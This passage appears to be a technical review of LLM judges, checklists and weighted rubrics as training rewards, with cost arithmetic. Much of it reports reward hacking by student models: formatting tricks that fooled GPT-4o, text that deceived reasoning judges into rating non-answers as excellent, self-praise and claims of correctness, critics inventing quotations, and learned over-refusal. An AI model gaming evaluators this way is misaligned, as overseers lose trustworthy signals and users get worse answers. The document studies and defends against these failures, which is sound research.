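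In one of the paper's examples, the user wants a list of exactly three bullets that mentions Paris but leaves out the word "travel". The checklist gives 2/3 to an answer that meets two of these requirements, while a strict pass-or-fail reward gives it 0. Suppose the student writes four answers, two that meet two requirements and two that meet one. Under the strict reward, all four score 0 and the student learns nothing. Under the checklist, they score 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

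A bad checklist can still mislead the student. The question "Is the response engaging?" adds a requirement the user never set. "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" combines two requirements, so an answer that meets only one gets no credit.

### Less noise, but a different target

Judges don't always give the same verdict on the same text. Suppose a judge says yes to a particular question about a particular answer with probability μ. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the average verdict is μ. A yes differs from this average by 1 − μ, and a no differs by μ. The variance, which is the average squared difference, is

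μ(1 − μ)² + (1 − μ)μ² = μ(1 − μ).

The variance of a single verdict is largest when μ is 1/2, where it equals 1/4. For K questions with independent verdicts, the variances add up, so the variance of the total is at most K/4. Averaging divides the total by K and its variance by K², so the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). This limit is about 0.083 for three questions and 0.042 for six, compared with 0.25 for a single verdict.

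In practice, the verdicts are not fully independent. If an answer's general style sways every verdict, the errors go in the same direction and averaging removes less of the noise, or none if the verdicts are always identical.

Partial credit also introduces bias, because it changes what the reward measures. If the goal is to meet every requirement, the answer that meets two out of three has failed and should score 0, but even a perfect judge would give it 2/3. Adding more questions doesn't solve this problem, because an answer that misses one requirement out of six still earns 5/6.

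Dash and colleagues proved a theorem about when the checklist is worth this bias. They compared the training update from a checklist with the update from one overall verdict, and measured how far each was from the ideal update, in which an answer scores 1 for meeting every requirement and 0 otherwise. The distance is the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. Assuming independent verdicts, the checklist is at least as good in either of two cases:

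- **The answer meets every requirement**, and the judge recognises a met requirement at least as often as it recognises a fully correct answer.
- **The answer misses a requirement**, and the square of its average checklist score, plus 1/(4K), is no greater than the rate at which the judge wrongly approves failed answers when asked for one overall verdict.

They also measured these rates for GPT-OSS-20B as a judge. It recognised 87.3% of met requirements but only 47.7% of fully correct answers, so the checklist is clearly better for answers that meet every requirement. The judge wrongly approved 28.3% of unmet requirements and 33.8% of failed answers. For failed answers, the comparison depends on how close they came to meeting every requirement.

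At these rates, an answer that meets one requirement out of three has an average checklist score of (0.873 + 0.283 + 0.283)/3, or 0.48. The square is 0.230, and adding 0.083 gives 0.313. This is below 0.338, so the checklist's update is closer to the ideal than the update from an overall verdict. But an answer that meets two out of three has an average score of 0.68, whose square alone is 0.457. This is above 0.338, so the checklist's update is further from the ideal.

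Dash and colleagues report that 81.5% of the answers they tested satisfied a related condition that considers only bias. But a failed answer can satisfy this condition only if it met at most about 9% of the requirements with GPT-OSS-20B, or under 1% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. In practice, the condition covers answers that met all the requirements or none. The theory therefore offers the least assurance for near misses, which benefit most from partial credit. It compares updates one answer at a time, though, so it omits a practical advantage of partial credit, the ability to rank a group of answers that have all failed.

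### How much the checklist and the judge matter

The experiments used Command R7B as the student and 56,339 prompts with constraints of the same 25 types as IFEval. A program can check all of these, so "soft" in Soft-RLVR describes the reward, not the constraints. The judge never saw the program's results, so Dash and colleagues could compare training with a judge against training with perfect checks. But the experiments didn't test requirements that a program can't check, such as friendliness.

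With checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, the student's IFEval score rose from 73.9 to 84.2 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and to 85.0 with GPT-OSS-120B. Training with the program brought the score to 88.9. The next table gives IFEval scores from shorter runs that varied the checklist and the judge. In these runs, training with the program brought the score to 87.2.

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
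|---|---|---|
| The student's starting model | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the true constraints helped the student more than switching to a judge six times the size. With the true constraints, the larger judge came within 0.6 points of the program. Even a good checklist could fail to help if the judge was poor. When the student's starting model judged answers using DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the score didn't improve.

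Whether checklists of separate questions did better than overall verdicts also depended on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, a student trained on checklists scored 84.2 and one trained on overall verdicts scored 80.8. With GPT-OSS-120B, overall verdicts did slightly better, scoring 85.6 to the checklists' 85.0.

GPT-OSS-120B's overall verdicts recognised only 55.2% of the answers that the program accepted, but some of these disagreements were about meaning. If a user asks for two science fiction books and the student suggests *1984* and *Brave New World*, the program counts two items and accepts the answer. A judge may reject it because many readers class both books as political fiction. In the comparison, this rejection counts as the judge's error, although a soft constraint would require this kind of reading.

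Dash and colleagues also trained the same student to imitate answers written by GPT-OSS-120B. This version scored 81.9 on IFEval, but its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 87.6 to 83.6. The student trained on the smaller model's judgments scored higher on IFEval, and its mathematics score rose to 89.6.

No program can check a judge's verdicts on real soft constraints, and the judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. If answers meet nine constraints out of ten, a judge that always returns "yes" is right 90% of the time but never catches a violation. In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on a measure that gives the rarer "no" and "partial" verdicts as much weight as "yes". The second measure is more relevant to training because every missed violation rewards the student for a mistake.

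### Rubrics with weights

The simplest rubric is a checklist that counts every item equally. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this by giving each criterion a weight, and tests two ways of turning the criteria into a reward.

In explicit aggregation, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program divides the total weight of the met criteria by the total weight of all of them. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake, which they call pitfalls, had a weight of 0.9. For the tenants' notice, a rubric might be:

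- **Essential (1.0):** says that the water will be off on Tuesday morning.
- **Important (0.7):** apologises for the trouble.
- **Optional (0.3):** suggests filling a kettle beforehand.
- **Pitfall (0.9):** avoids blaming the tenants.

The weights add up to 2.9. A notice that lacks only the apology scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. One that lacks only the day and time scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, which is high for a notice that leaves out its main point. If there is only one criterion and a program can check it, the formula gives an ordinary checkable reward.

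In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric, with the labels but no numerical weights, and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose the weights, but it's harder to tell why an answer received its score.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive, and its rubric requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. The judge doesn't need to know the right dose to check this, because the rubric contains it.

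Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with rewarding a plain 1-to-10 rating, it raised scores in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored HealthBench, so the GPQA-Diamond gain is more independent evidence.

A further experiment, trained and tested on separate parts of HealthBench, shows where the improvement came from. All the rubric rows use implicit aggregation.

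| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without that answer. According to the paper, even its weakest rubric method significantly beat rating against a reference, but the difference here is only 0.3 points. Putting the reference answer's content into the rubric produced a larger gain.

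The weights mattered little. In another set of runs, the student scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the importance labels. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so covering more aspects of a good answer seems to help more than ranking them. Rubrics written for each question also did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise.

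*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) combined judges and programs to score checklist items. Training on these scores improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks tested, including by 6 points on InFoBench, which tests how well models follow detailed instructions. None of the other training methods in the comparison improved all five.

### Are judges the bottleneck?

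Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about judges in *TinyJudge*. They split the instructions from Peng and colleagues' dataset into hard and soft constraints and trained students on one kind or both, with Qwen3-32B judging the soft ones. The student Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 80.8 on IFEval after training on hard constraints alone, 78.4 after both and 77.8 after soft constraints alone. The students trained only on soft constraints earned the highest rewards during training but did worse on the tests, which is a sign of reward hacking (see the next section).

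Zeng and colleagues conclude that judges are currently unreliable as a source of rewards, but their results support only the narrower claim that adding judged soft constraints to hard ones helped little. For each of four students, the average score after training on both kinds was within 0.6 points of the score after training on hard constraints alone. Three of the five benchmarks in that average test only hard constraints. On CFBench, which tests both, the mixed training was 2 to 3 points better for two students and made no difference for the other two.

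Peng and colleagues had found a ten-point gain on CFBench from adding a judge. The choice of student may explain the difference. Peng and colleagues trained TULU 3 SFT, which had not been through reinforcement learning, whereas Zeng and colleagues started from finished assistants, which probably had less to learn about tone and style.

Zeng and colleagues also compared judges with human experts on 200 CFBench examples. They measured precision, which normally means the share of approved answers that deserve approval. A program checking hard constraints reached 96.0%. The table gives the judges' precision on soft constraints.

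| Judge | All constraints in one call | One constraint per call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.5 | 83.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3 | 88.7 |

Every judge was more precise when given one constraint at a time. When the judges saw all the constraints together, they tended to overlook violations. This favours Soft-RLVR's separate questions over the single call that Peng and colleagues used.

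Some kinds of soft constraint were also more useful for training than others. Zeng and colleagues sorted them into seven categories and trained a separate student on each. The starting model scored 44 on CFBench. The students trained on style and structure each scored 50, the one trained on meaning scored 49, and the other four scored 45 to 47. A student trained on all seven categories together scored only 47.

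The weaker categories may not have been very soft. The paper's examples include keeping every sentence under a word limit and starting every list item with a particular symbol, which a program could check more reliably than a judge. Part of the problem may therefore be that some hard constraints were misclassified as soft.

TinyJudge replaces the large judge with three models of about 0.6 billion parameters, one each for style, structure and meaning. Gemini 3.0 Pro labelled example answers as meeting or missing a constraint, and the small models learned to predict those labels. During training, each small model judges its own type of constraint, while programs check the hard constraints. The reward is the average of the programs' verdicts plus the average of the small models' verdicts.

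With TinyJudge, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the five benchmarks rose from 51.6 to 61.5, compared with 57.3 when Qwen3-32B judged the same three types of constraint. On CFBench, the model scored 54 with TinyJudge and 49 with Qwen3-32B. Specialisation seems to account for part of this advantage. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the average score on IFEval and CFBench was 68.8 using three specialists and 66.8 using one judge trained for all three types.

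Zeng and colleagues also report that their small judges were up to 12 points more precise than Qwen3-32B. But Gemini 3.0 Pro supplied both the small judges' training labels and the test's correct answers, so the result partly measures how well they learned to agree with Gemini. The student's benchmark scores are better evidence, especially on IFEval, where a program scores the responses. The small judges are also less flexible, because a developer has to collect labels and train another judge for each new type of soft constraint, whereas a general judge only needs a new question.

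## How do students exploit a judge, and what reduces it?

Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a case that researchers found by accident while training Qwen3-4B to answer questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, the student's judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The student had learned a style of formatting that GPT-4o tended to accept, not the facts themselves, since only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. Three other students and every other mix of rewards in the same set of experiments looked normal, so several normal runs don't show that a judge is safe to use in the next one.

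### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

GRPO updates the student using only the judge's scores, so it reinforces an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts just as it would a good one. The student then writes more empty answers, and the judge accepts more of them. A judging error that is rare when developers test the judge can therefore end up producing most of the reward.

Most judges have several such weaknesses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which one a student will find first by calculating each one's exposure, the number of wrongly rewarded answers it should produce at each training step. The paper's runs used 256 answers per step. Suppose the student writes one kind of empty answer 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of them. The exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 1.5. If the judge accepts 90% of another kind but the student writes it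 only 0.5% of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. The first kind should therefore spread sooner, even though the judge catches it more often.

They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter student that solved mathematics problems and seven judges that compared its answers with known ones. Without intervention, the student produced the 14 patterns being studied only 19 times in 174,760 answers, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. They therefore added the patterns to the student's earlier training data at chosen rates. The student then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Because the researchers added the patterns themselves, these results show which weakness a student exploits first, but not how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

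Students exploited the judge only on problems they could rarely solve. This is because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, but if it accepts seven, each gets only +0.38. On a hard problem, a fake answer is often the only one the judge accepts. Choosing problems that the student can often solve honestly should therefore reduce exploitation somewhat.

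Blocking a known exploit helped less. In four further runs, a rule refused any reward for one pattern, as a developer might do after noticing it, but the student exploited a different pattern each time. Judges that were accurate on ordinary answers could also be exploited. On the hard problems, students exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, and a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Changing the judge may work better than adding rules one by one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges often reward superficial answers, and that adding artificial examples to their training data (data augmentation) makes them more robust.

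### Planting a bias to watch it spread

In real training, nobody knows the true quality of every answer, so it is hard to tell when hacking starts or which bias caused it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by planting a bias deliberately. In its environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric. A second judge checks for a feature unrelated to quality, which earns the answer a bonus of 0.5. The student trains on the total, while the researchers track the rubric score separately.

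The experiment used four planted preferences: for particular words, for phrases of blessing, for a certain layout and for answers that praise themselves. The student was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of preference and dataset, and the table shows when it began. The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer had the preferred feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer had it. It comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking.

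| Prompts | Planted preference | Step when hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| General instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Medical questions | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

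Features that were more common in good answers spread early, probably because training reinforced them along with the answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the student took much longer to learn that it raised the reward. There were only six runs, but the features spread in the same order when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the student hardly ever produced the feature in the two combinations without hacking. This fits the idea of exposure, since GRPO can't reinforce something the student never writes. Once hacking began, difficulty also affected how fast it spread. The layout habit spread more slowly than the others, and the student could produce the required layout only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

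The hacking hurt the student's performance. Training without a planted bias raised its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bias and fell to 36.1 with self-praise. The other biases also erased some or all of the student's gains on these tests. Yet several of the affected students did about as well as before on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same features.

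They also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It is given the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, but not the planted bias, and it compares early answers with late ones to find habits that have spread. In five of the six runs, the best version identified the start of the hacking to within 16 steps. In the sixth, where the layout habit grew slowly, it was 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. The comparison doesn't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained hacking. The agent only detects hacking, so somebody still has to repair the reward.

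### Does it help if the judge reasons first?

A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring should be harder to fool than one that scores immediately. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 study from Meta and Yale, tested this idea by treating the scores of a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as ground truth. The large model scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. They then used the smaller judges to train students and had the large model score the students' answers to 1,000 new prompts, which made it easy to spot a student that had improved only according to its own judge.

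Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the large model's score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded scores close to the large model's. The large model was thus distilled into the judges, while the students (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) received only the judge's expected score.

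Most students of non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. The large model's ratings of the same students rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

Students of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to do much better. The large model's ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers read the answers and found that the ratings rose because the student had learned to write text that didn't answer the request but led the judge to rate the response as excellent. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected from one Llama student used this strategy.

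The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama student beat the benchmark's baseline model about 90% of the time, ranking above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions several times to warn it about this kind of answer, but it still gave high scores. The other two students did not score as high on the benchmark.

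Further experiments examined which part of the judge's training caused the difference. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. It is 100 when the judge and the large model always give the same score and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the large model | Large model's final ratings of the students |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
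| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned through GRPO alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned through GRPO alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitated the large model's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitated the large model's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what happened in training. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet their students were at opposite extremes. With rubrics written by the large model, the 14-billion-parameter judge had the highest agreement in the table, but its students still hacked it.

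The researchers conclude that a judge needs access to the large model's reasoning. The result could also arise because a judge that has imitated this reasoning has picked up the large model's weaknesses too, so that both overrate the same answers. In that case, the high ratings partly measure how similar the two models are.

Longer reasoning had a similar effect. Judges with 8 billion parameters learned to reason for an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens. Students of the judge that reasoned least hacked it most severely, and students of the judge that reasoned longest received the highest ratings from the large model. Longer reasoning stopped the simpler kind of hacking, but the students with the highest ratings were among those that had learned a more sophisticated kind, deception.

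The same thing happened when the judges compared answers in pairs. The Llama student trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, about level with o3, again by deceiving the judge.

In these experiments, training each student with a reasoning judge took 32 Nvidia A100 processors for the student and another 32 for the judge. A run of 1,200 steps lasted about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 processor-hours. Preparing a judge also took about 10 hours on eight processors for each pass through the imitation data, and about 20 hours on 32 processors for every 100 steps of GRPO. Comparing answers in pairs made student training about six times slower, so the experiments used it only on a small scale.

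### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

A rubric gives the judge narrower questions, but the judge may still give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two failures separately.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel's judgments were never used as rewards.

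Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share is a cautious estimate of how much of the student's current progress is false, because a case isn't counted if even one panel member accepts it.

| Verifier | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

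Most of the new credit given by the weak verifier was eventually undeserved. Larger students, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on the medical questions. On HealthBench, the student trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the student trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier treated the answer as stating something it hadn't. In the remaining 29%, the answer was about the right topic but didn't make the required point. With the tenants' notice, a verifier making these mistakes might give full credit for "names the day and the time" to a notice that says only "Tuesday", find an apology in "We know this is a busy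 week", or accept any mention of plumbing as a warning that the water will be off.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria, as Dash and colleagues' checklists do, should help with the first kind. For the other two, the judge can be required to show its evidence. Students in *OPD Before RL* (2026) learned to earn credit by claiming that their answers were correct. In one run, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric scores in those groups gave the student nothing to learn from. The researchers then told the judge to ignore such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. Regrading the answers this way lowered the scores, and checking that the quotations were genuine lowered them only slightly further. This is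 evidence that the new instructions expose inflated scores, but not that they would withstand a student trained against them, which is harder.

Better verdicts can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the student trained on medical questions by the strong verifier. The panel's models preferred the trained student on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained student's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

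The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid or on whether its statements were true. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the student met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and they did not train a student on a better balanced rubric to see if the problem went away.

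The strong verifier still limited the damage. Overall quality fell in all four runs, by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one on medical questions, and by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively on scientific ones. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore benefit from a better judge, but also needs criteria that penalise errors and padding.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a change that takes fewer resources. At each training step, a program randomly removes some of the rubric's criteria and scores all the answers to a prompt on those that remain. The student can't rely on one fixed template, because the criteria that count vary from step to step. This makes the listed criteria harder to game, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

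### Can other judges catch the problem?

The panel caught what the training verifier missed, which is a good reason to evaluate a student with models from other companies. But in the Meta and Yale study, the deception that fooled a small Qwen judge also fooled two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, although the Qwen judge had learned from one of them. Three models from three companies are a stronger check than that, but they can still make the same mistake.

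Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found the opposite mistake, in which judges reject good answers. The students answered factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. With the judges' usual settings, too many wrong answers passed, so the researchers raised the threshold for acceptance.

At the strictest setting, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, then refused to answer 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly, though none of them had appeared in training. With the words "I don't know" blocked, it still gave the right capital 94% of the time, so training had not erased the answers. The student's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal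 that it was refusing nearly all the questions in this category.

Voting didn't solve the problem. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers, and the students lost 85% to 95% of the category. Among judges from four different developers, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too. Neither a jury nor repeated calls to a single judge can remove errors that the judgments share.

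### Setting a critic against the student

Debate gives the judge help from a model as capable as the student. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a student from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not have the correct answers. A second copy of the student acted as a critic and argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The two roles shared weights, so one model learned both to solve problems and to find faults.

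Without a critic, the student learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or critic. The judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to accept claims that the student hadn't justified. The scores it gave rose while the student's accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. The student's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the program.

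The two-point gain is small. The more important result is that the student with a critic stayed near its peak accuracy while the other declined. A developer without known answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so may not know when to stop training.

The critic could also hack the judge. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalise any excess. They believe that debate training without such restrictions leads to a hacked judge by default. However, 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error.

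They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. It then became easier to hack, and the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Giving the solver a chance to reply made up for much of this, and accuracy came close to that achieved with the normal judge and no reply. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra round. (A later section asks whether the judge's own skill or its distance from the student sets the damage.)

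Debate was slower and harder to set up. Only half of each batch trained the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter. The critic also had to train alongside the solver. In preliminary tests, debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic.

The evidence comes from one kind of task, in which every problem has a definite answer. A critic can point to a wrong calculation, but it is easier to argue either way about whether a notice sounds friendly. Even in mathematics, the findings conflict. Kenton and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate made the solver more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false criticisms. One difference Kenton and colleagues point to is that the student in that work could already solve most of the easier problems before training.

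Comparing two solutions without a critic was worse than doing nothing in these experiments. The judge chose between solutions for reasons other than correctness, and students hacked it faster than when it scored one solution at a time. Asking the student to set out its work in numbered steps also lowered its accuracy. Comparison may be more useful for creative writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured how often stories repeated phrases, with lower scores meaning less repetition. The untrained model scored 11.5, and a student trained on ordinary rubric scores got 13.6. A student trained on pairwise comparisons with a planned sequence of criteria got 7.5. Because the comparisons and the sequence were introduced together, the comparisons may not account for all of the improvement, and less repetition doesn't rule out other kinds of hacking.

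### Stopping in time

If hacking starts late, a developer can keep a version of the student from before it began, but that version is hard to identify. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training verifier's score was highest at or near the end, so it didn't show when to stop. Having a panel of leading models check every version would show when quality peaked, but it is expensive.

The student's own probabilities can indicate roughly when the panel's score peaks, without an outside judge. The student first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. A program then calculates how likely the student would be to write the same answers without the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means that the student already writes as though it had seen the rubric. In each run, the gap was closest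 to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, and the two measures rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The method has only been tried on one family of students, with one run per setting. It can't detect anything missing from the rubric, because it measures how well the student has absorbed the rubric as written.

A KL penalty is meant to make stopping training less urgent by keeping the student close to its starting point. The evidence that it works here is poor. In the Meta and Yale study, adding one did not prevent students from hacking the non-reasoning judges. Yue and Vance used a weight of 0.2, five times the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, and their students still gave up on questions about former capitals. The penalty applies to any change in the student's probabilities, whether an improvement or an exploit. A small change, such as saying "I don't know" to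 one kind of question, incurs little penalty and can raise the reward substantially. A heavier penalty would also limit the improvement that the judge is meant to encourage.

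## What does a judge cost during training?

Most defences against exploitation need more compute for each verdict, whether for a stronger judge, longer reasoning or a critic. The judge scores every answer the student writes during training, so a small increase per verdict adds up to a large one over a whole run.

### Counting calls and tokens

At each training step, the number of calls to the judge is

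P × G × C,

where P is the number of prompts, G is the number of answers to each prompt and C is the number of calls per answer. C equals the number of criteria if the judge considers them one at a time, and 1 if it considers them all together. If each call reads R tokens and writes W tokens, the step uses P × G × C × (R + W) tokens.

Suppose a training step has 64 prompts with 8 answers each, and every rubric has 6 criteria. There are 512 answers, so the judge runs 3,072 times if each criterion has its own call and 512 times if all six share one. Suppose the prompt and the judge's instructions take up 200 tokens, an answer 500 and a criterion 50.

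| Setup | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per criterion, up to 4,096 tokens each | 3,072 | 2.3 million | Up to 12.6 million |
| One call per criterion, one-token verdicts | 3,072 | 2.3 million | 3,072 |
| One call per answer, up to 4,096 tokens each | 512 | 0.5 million | Up to 2.1 million |
| One call per answer, one overall verdict in one token | 512 | 0.5 million | 512 |

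A judge that gives a one-token verdict writes almost nothing, but it still has to read every answer. Writing is usually the more expensive part, because a model writes one token at a time but can process the text it reads all at once. Companies that sell access to models usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads.

If six calls judge the same answer and each puts its criterion last, the server can process the shared first 700 tokens once and reuse the result. It then processes 700 + 6 × 50 = 1,000 new tokens per answer, the same as a single combined call. With this reuse, separate questions take much less compute than the table indicates, provided the verdicts are short.

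Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) arranged their judges' prompts this way in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, and also measured the cost of grading answers to HealthBench's medical questions. The last column of the next table shows the cost of grading 96,000 answers at their prices. That is about the number of answers in one of their training runs (100 steps of 120 prompts with 8 answers each).

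| Judge | Calls per answer | Tokens per answer | Cost of 96,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 21,321 | $12,787 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 | 17,093 | $9,571 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 5,498 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 5,514 | $43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.3 | 6,157 | $8 |

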